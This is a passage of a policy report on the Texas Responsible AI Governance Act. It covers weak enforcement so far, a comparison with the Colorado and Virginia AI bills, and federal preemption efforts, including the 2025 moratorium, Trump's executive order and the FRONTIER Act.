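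Other laws added protections in particular industries. Chambers' *Big Tech, Big Law* (2026) lists SB 815, which restricts the use of automated systems to make adverse determinations in insurance, and SB 1188, which requires health-care providers to review medical records that AI creates, but neither law covers hiring.

### Complaints in place of lawsuits

David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation answered Welch's complaint about private lawsuits. He told the Tribune that the attorney general would be "a new sheriff in Texas' digital town" and that Texans could report problems to the office through an online portal.

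People can now file those complaints, but they may get little in return. The Texas Attorney General's *Here's what you need to know before you file a complaint* directs people with AI complaints to the office's privacy form. They receive a confirmation number, but the office warns that it may not contact them again. It reviews complaints "for informational purposes" and cannot give legal advice. Complaints are also public, which could deter someone harmed by an AI system in a sensitive setting such as health care.

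Even if the attorney general sues and wins, none of the Act's remedies compensates the person who complained.

But private lawsuits would not have solved the whole problem. The 700 people rejected from the second group would still have had to prove intent, and they would have lost for the same reason as the attorney general. A right to sue would matter most when there was good evidence of intent, such as an incriminating email, but the attorney general did not sue because of other priorities. To protect people from accidental discrimination, the legislature would also have had to change the intent standard.

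### What has happened since January 2026

The Act has had few visible effects so far. In June 2026, Driscoll reported no lawsuits by the attorney general and no penalties under it. The lawsuit against OpenAI in October relied on older laws, and no case under the Act appears to have become public since. Investigations are harder to rule out, because the attorney general can demand documents without announcing it.

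The lack of lawsuits is weak evidence for either side. Supporters could say companies are complying, and critics could say the bans are too narrow to catch anyone. Some disputes may also have ended during the cure period.

The sandbox and the council were also slow to start. Chambers found in May that the Department of Information Resources had not publicized a standard way to apply to the sandbox, and Driscoll reported in June that the state had announced no participants. GovTech's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies* reported that Tony Sauerhoff, who runs the department, told its board that summer that appointments to the council were still pending. The council had issued no guidance by June, perhaps because it lacked members.

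The six agencies in that headline are using a separate government sandbox that SB 1964 created, not the Act's own. The Act's clearest practical result is a standard notice the department has published, which agencies can use to tell people they are dealing with AI.

Attorney General Ken Paxton has been much busier under older laws:

- In September 2024, Paxton settled with Pieces Technologies, which had advertised that its hospital AI produced a "severe hallucination" less than once per 100,000 outputs. Paxton alleged that its accuracy claims were misleading. The company agreed to explain its metrics and warn customers about harmful uses.
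- In December 2024, the office began investigating more than a dozen companies over children's privacy and safety, including how children interact with AI products.
- In August 2025, it demanded information from chatbot platforms that allegedly marketed themselves as mental health tools.
- In May 2026, Paxton sued Netflix, Meta and WhatsApp under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act and opened an investigation into Meta's AI glasses, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026).

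In his suit against OpenAI, Paxton is seeking more than HB 1709 would have required. He wants a court to order the company to block minors from ChatGPT and to get approval from a court-appointed evaluator before releasing new models, Klibanoff reported. HB 1709 did not require outside approval.

These cases support the argument that Texas can police AI companies without the Act, but they are mainly about deception, privacy and children's safety. None involves an AI tool that discriminated in hiring, lending or housing, so they do little to address the advocates' main complaint.

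Enforcement may change in 2027. Nathan Johnson won the November 2026 election for attorney general and will be the first Democrat to hold the office in almost 30 years (Klibanoff, 2026, *Nathan Johnson wins Texas attorney general's office in big upset*). Democrats also won the races for governor and lieutenant governor (Klibanoff and Mahajan, 2026, *Democrats seize power in Texas, ending decades of GOP dominance*). The governor, lieutenant governor and speaker of the House appoint the AI council, so the new governor and lieutenant governor could fill any of their seats that are still empty when they take office.

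Johnson could investigate more companies and ask for the results of their hiring tools. But unless the legislature changes the Act, he would still need to prove that an employer intended the gap those results revealed.

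## Texas among the state AI bills and in the fight over federal preemption

Colorado's 2024 AI law was the model for HB 1709, but its main duties never took effect. The Colorado law would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, intentional or not. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it with reservations and later asked Congress to override state AI laws. In August 2025, Polis called a special session to amend the law. Legislators could not agree on substantive changes and only moved the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, as Evans (2026), a Republican congressman from Colorado, recounted in a letter to the US Commerce Department.

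Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's law on April 9, 2026. The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and a federal court then blocked the law, according to a June commentary by the lawyer Andy Jung for the pro-business Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026). On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that he signed it before any court had ruled on the suits, so the court's order probably paused the law without ruling it unconstitutional.

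No company ever had to follow the Colorado rules, so neither supporters nor critics can cite their results to show what HB 1709 would have done in Texas. Evans cites an estimate that Colorado could lose 40,000 jobs by 2030 because of its law, but that is a projection.

### Virginia's veto

Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill, HB 2094, in February 2025. It covered AI used in important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, health care and education. Developers would have had to disclose their systems' risks and limits, and deployers would have needed a risk management plan or a recognized framework. Its requirements were lighter than Colorado's, but the bill passed by only two votes in the Senate and four in the House, as Andrews reported in *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill*.

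Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on March 24, 2025. He argued that existing laws already covered discrimination, privacy and data use, that the bill's "rigid framework" did not suit a fast-moving industry, and that the burden would fall hardest on small firms without large legal departments. He could have returned the bill with amendments but chose not to. The legislature did not override the veto, which would have required two-thirds of both chambers.

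Capriglione had filed HB 149 ten days earlier, so the veto cannot have caused the Texas rewrite. But Youngkin and the free-market critics of the first Texas draft both thought Colorado-style rules were too burdensome.

In *Veto of Virginia AI Bill Raises Questions About the Future of State-Level Regulation*, Levi and Ridgway, lawyers at Skadden, suggested that the veto might be a sign that AI regulation was becoming a partisan issue, with state Republicans adopting the Trump administration's position. Texas only partly fits this pattern. A Republican wrote HB 1709, and a Republican legislature then passed HB 149 by large majorities, so Texas Republicans were willing to regulate AI, though not in the way Colorado did.

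Colorado's approach also had critics who thought it was too weak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, told Andrews it was "pleased" by the veto because the Virginia bill had too many loopholes. A bill of this kind could lose support both from businesses that thought its requirements were too demanding and from advocates who thought it had too many exemptions.

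### Second, third or fourth

Connecticut's SB 2, another bill on high-risk systems, passed the state Senate in 2025, but the House never voted on it. The two best-known state AI laws enacted after TRAIGA focus on advanced models rather than on whether tenants and job applicants get fair decisions. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and submit summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires developers to report safety incidents.

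Lawyers have called Texas the second, third or fourth state with a comprehensive AI law, depending on which earlier laws they count. Andrews listed California, Colorado and Utah as states that passed AI governance bills in 2024, which would make Texas fourth. Texas is third if California is left out because it passed a set of narrower laws. Utah's law was largely about disclosure, so a stricter count would include only Colorado's and put Texas second.

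### The ten-year moratorium

Texas's congressional delegation led part of the campaign against state AI laws. In April 2025 US Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, attacked the original TRAIGA, which Capriglione had already replaced.

In May, House Republicans added to the federal budget bill a moratorium that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Capriglione opposed the moratorium. The U.S. House passed the budget bill during HB 149's last week in the Texas Legislature, so Texas lawmakers were finishing a law that Congress might soon make unenforceable.

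Governor Abbott addressed this problem in his signing message of June 22. He told state agencies to protect Texas's federal funding if Congress barred states from enforcing AI rules, which presumably meant holding off on enforcement.

By then Cruz had changed the moratorium. Senate rules allow a budget bill to pass with a simple majority only if its provisions directly affect the budget, and a plain ban on state laws might have failed that test. Cruz's version instead offered states a share of a $500 million AI infrastructure fund if they gave up regulating AI for ten years. Texas could have kept the Act, but The Texas Tribune reported that doing so would likely put its share at risk.

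Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, thought the wording put all $42 billion of a federal broadband program at risk. Texas's other senator, the Republican John Cornyn, was uneasy about how the provision would affect the new state law. State Senator Angela Paxton, also a Republican, called the provision "federal overreach".

On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. Even Cruz voted to take it out.

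### Sixteen senators and a reply

Republican leaders in the US House tried again that autumn. By mid-November they were considering adding preemption to the annual defense bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025).

Angela Paxton organized a letter to Cruz and Cornyn against any such measure. Sixteen of the 31 Texas state senators signed it, nine Republicans and seven Democrats. They argued that a moratorium would undo the state's work on child pornography, privacy and discrimination, and that state protections like these "do not interfere with legitimate innovation".

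The senators were right that a broad moratorium would have suspended the Act, but they probably overstated the wider loss. The House's 2025 version exempted laws that apply to AI and other products alike, and Texas has relied on such laws in its main cases against AI companies.

Texas Policy Research's *Why Texas Should Welcome a Federal Pause on State AI Laws* answered the senators directly. The think tank called HB 149 a "cautionary example" and argued that it began as an attempt to protect children and privacy and grew into a "sweeping framework". In fact, the legislation narrowed over time, since HB 149 replaced a much broader bill and lost further provisions in the House. The group also objected to "heavy documentation requirements" that the enrolled text does not contain.

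Its case for a federal pause rests on the patchwork argument, which NetChoice also made, and not on those details. That argument applies even to a light law. But the Act adds less to the patchwork than most state AI laws do, because a company that does not intend to do anything the Act prohibits faces few new requirements.

In early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). The administration then acted without Congress.

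### The executive order

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025, with Cruz standing beside him. It works in several ways:

- The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- States with laws of that kind lose access to part of their federal broadband money.
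- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when federal consumer protection law overrides state AI rules, and the Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard.

Baker Botts' *March 2026 federal deadlines that will reshape the AI regulatory landscape* points out that the order names only Colorado's law. The order's main objection to that law is that it imposes liability for disparate impact. Texas had already taken the White House's side on this issue, as the Act states that disparate impact alone does not prove intent to discriminate.

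Even so, David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation told Roll Call that there was "a lot of disappointment" in Texas (*State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order*, 2026). His group and Texas Policy Research both favor limited government, but he saw Trump's order as punishing Texas for a good law, while Texas Policy Research wanted Washington to override that law.

Dunmoyer and Kevin Welch of EFF-Austin both thought parts of the Act might fit the order's exceptions for child safety and for a state government's own use of AI. Those exceptions would cover the ban on AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material and the rules for state agencies. However, the exceptions appear in the section on what the White House should ask Congress to preempt, and they do not expressly stop the task force from suing or Commerce from listing a law.

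Welch also expected politics to protect Texas, because the administration tends to use funding threats against Democratic states. That is plausible, but Republican states can still face opposition from the White House. In February 2026 it sent Utah a memo calling a Republican legislator's AI safety bill "unfixable".

The order threatens only part of Texas's broadband money. The Tribune put the state's allocation at up to $3.3 billion, and Roll Call reported that Texas had approval to spend $1.27 billion on building connections. The order affects only "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after those projects, which would be roughly $2 billion for Texas. For projects already approved, it does not force the choice that Dunmoyer described as possible, between keeping the AI law and connecting rural communities.

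Outside Colorado, the order has so far produced more delay than enforcement. The Commerce list was due on March 11, 2026, but Jung wrote on June 22 that the department still had not published it. No list naming Texas appears to have come out since. Evans and Representative Nick Langworthy of New York had urged Commerce to include laws from Colorado and New York. They did not mention Texas, but they were writing about their own states, so the omission does not show that they approved of the Texas law.

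The broadband agency's guidance is also delayed. In September the agency said it would decide on other uses of the leftover money only after another round of connecting homes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). The steps in that round could take up to 277 days, or until about June 2027.

The threat may still have influenced legislators. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* reports that the threat led Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills. In Texas, where the legislature did not meet in 2026, Dunmoyer heard members say they would "wait and see". The order could discourage Texas from adding to the Act even if it never leads to a lawsuit against the state.

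### What Congress might preempt now

In a four-page framework sent to Congress on March 20, 2026, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state laws imposing undue burdens. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that these included laws on AI developers' liability. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules could displace laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

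Proposals in Congress became narrower over the year. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state rules aimed specifically at developing AI models for three years. It would not affect general laws or state rules on using or deploying AI. On July 23 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, cosponsored by Trahan, which would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

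The table compares what each federal measure would probably mean for the Texas law.

| Federal measure | Main effect on states | Probable effect on the Act |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | No enforcement of state AI laws for ten years | Suspends the bans and disclosure duties |
| Cruz's version, June 2025 | States that regulate AI lose a share of $500 million | Texas can keep the law but probably loses the money |
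| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and lost broadband money over "onerous" laws | None unless federal officials single Texas out |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | No state rules aimed at model development for three years | Developers could challenge some bans; rules for deployers survive |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new state duties on developers in three areas | Little or none |

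The entry for the June draft is the least certain. The Texas law's bans apply to anyone who "develops or deploys" a system with a prohibited aim, and a developer could argue that the word "develops" makes the bans a regulation of model development. The FRONTIER Act poses less of a problem because the Texas law requires no risk reports, audits or incident reports from private developers. The FRONTIER Act also preserves state rules for deployers, protections for minors and state purchasing.

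None of these measures had become law by December 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

Democrats won control of both chambers in the November midterms and will write the next version after they take over in January 2027. On November 19 Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one but not weaker ones. That should work well enough for Texas, since its Act barely addresses the catastrophic risks the FRONTIER Act covers. Texas would gain federal rules in that area and keep its own in others.

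A broad moratorium and a quick end to the dispute both now look unlikely. Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill must still survive a presidential veto. The task force can also keep suing states in the meantime.

Texas may respond to such a suit differently than it would have under Abbott. Dunmoyer said in February that whether Texas fought one could depend on who became attorney general, and voters chose a Democrat, Nathan Johnson. They also replaced Abbott with Gina Hinojosa, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). Hinojosa could presumably give agencies different instructions from those in Abbott's signing message.

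### Whether Washington caused the rewrite

The dates don't fit well with the explanation that Texas Republicans narrowed TRAIGA to placate Washington. Capriglione dropped the high-risk framework in March 2025, before Cruz attacked the old bill in April and the moratorium appeared in May. Capriglione has said that most of the work came first, which is consistent with the Texas House passing its version on April 23.

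Robert Brown, the Latham & Watkins lawyer, thought no version of the law could have survived the moratorium, so a weaker bill would have been no safer. The same was broadly true of Cruz's funding condition, which required states to stop regulating AI, not just to regulate it lightly.

After the moratorium appeared, the Texas Senate exempted banks from part of the law but also required health-care providers to tell patients about AI. Legislators trying to make the bill less objectionable to Washington would have had little reason to add that requirement.

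An indirect influence is harder to rule out, because Trump had returned to office in January 2025 opposed to most AI regulation, and Texas Republicans would have known that when they rewrote the bill. But Texas business and free-market groups were objecting to the draft before then, and their complaints are enough to explain what Capriglione removed.

The rewrite later proved useful in Washington. It removed liability for unintended discrimination, which the executive order attacked nine months after HB 149 was filed. It also removed the developer reports, which a law like the FRONTIER Act might have displaced.
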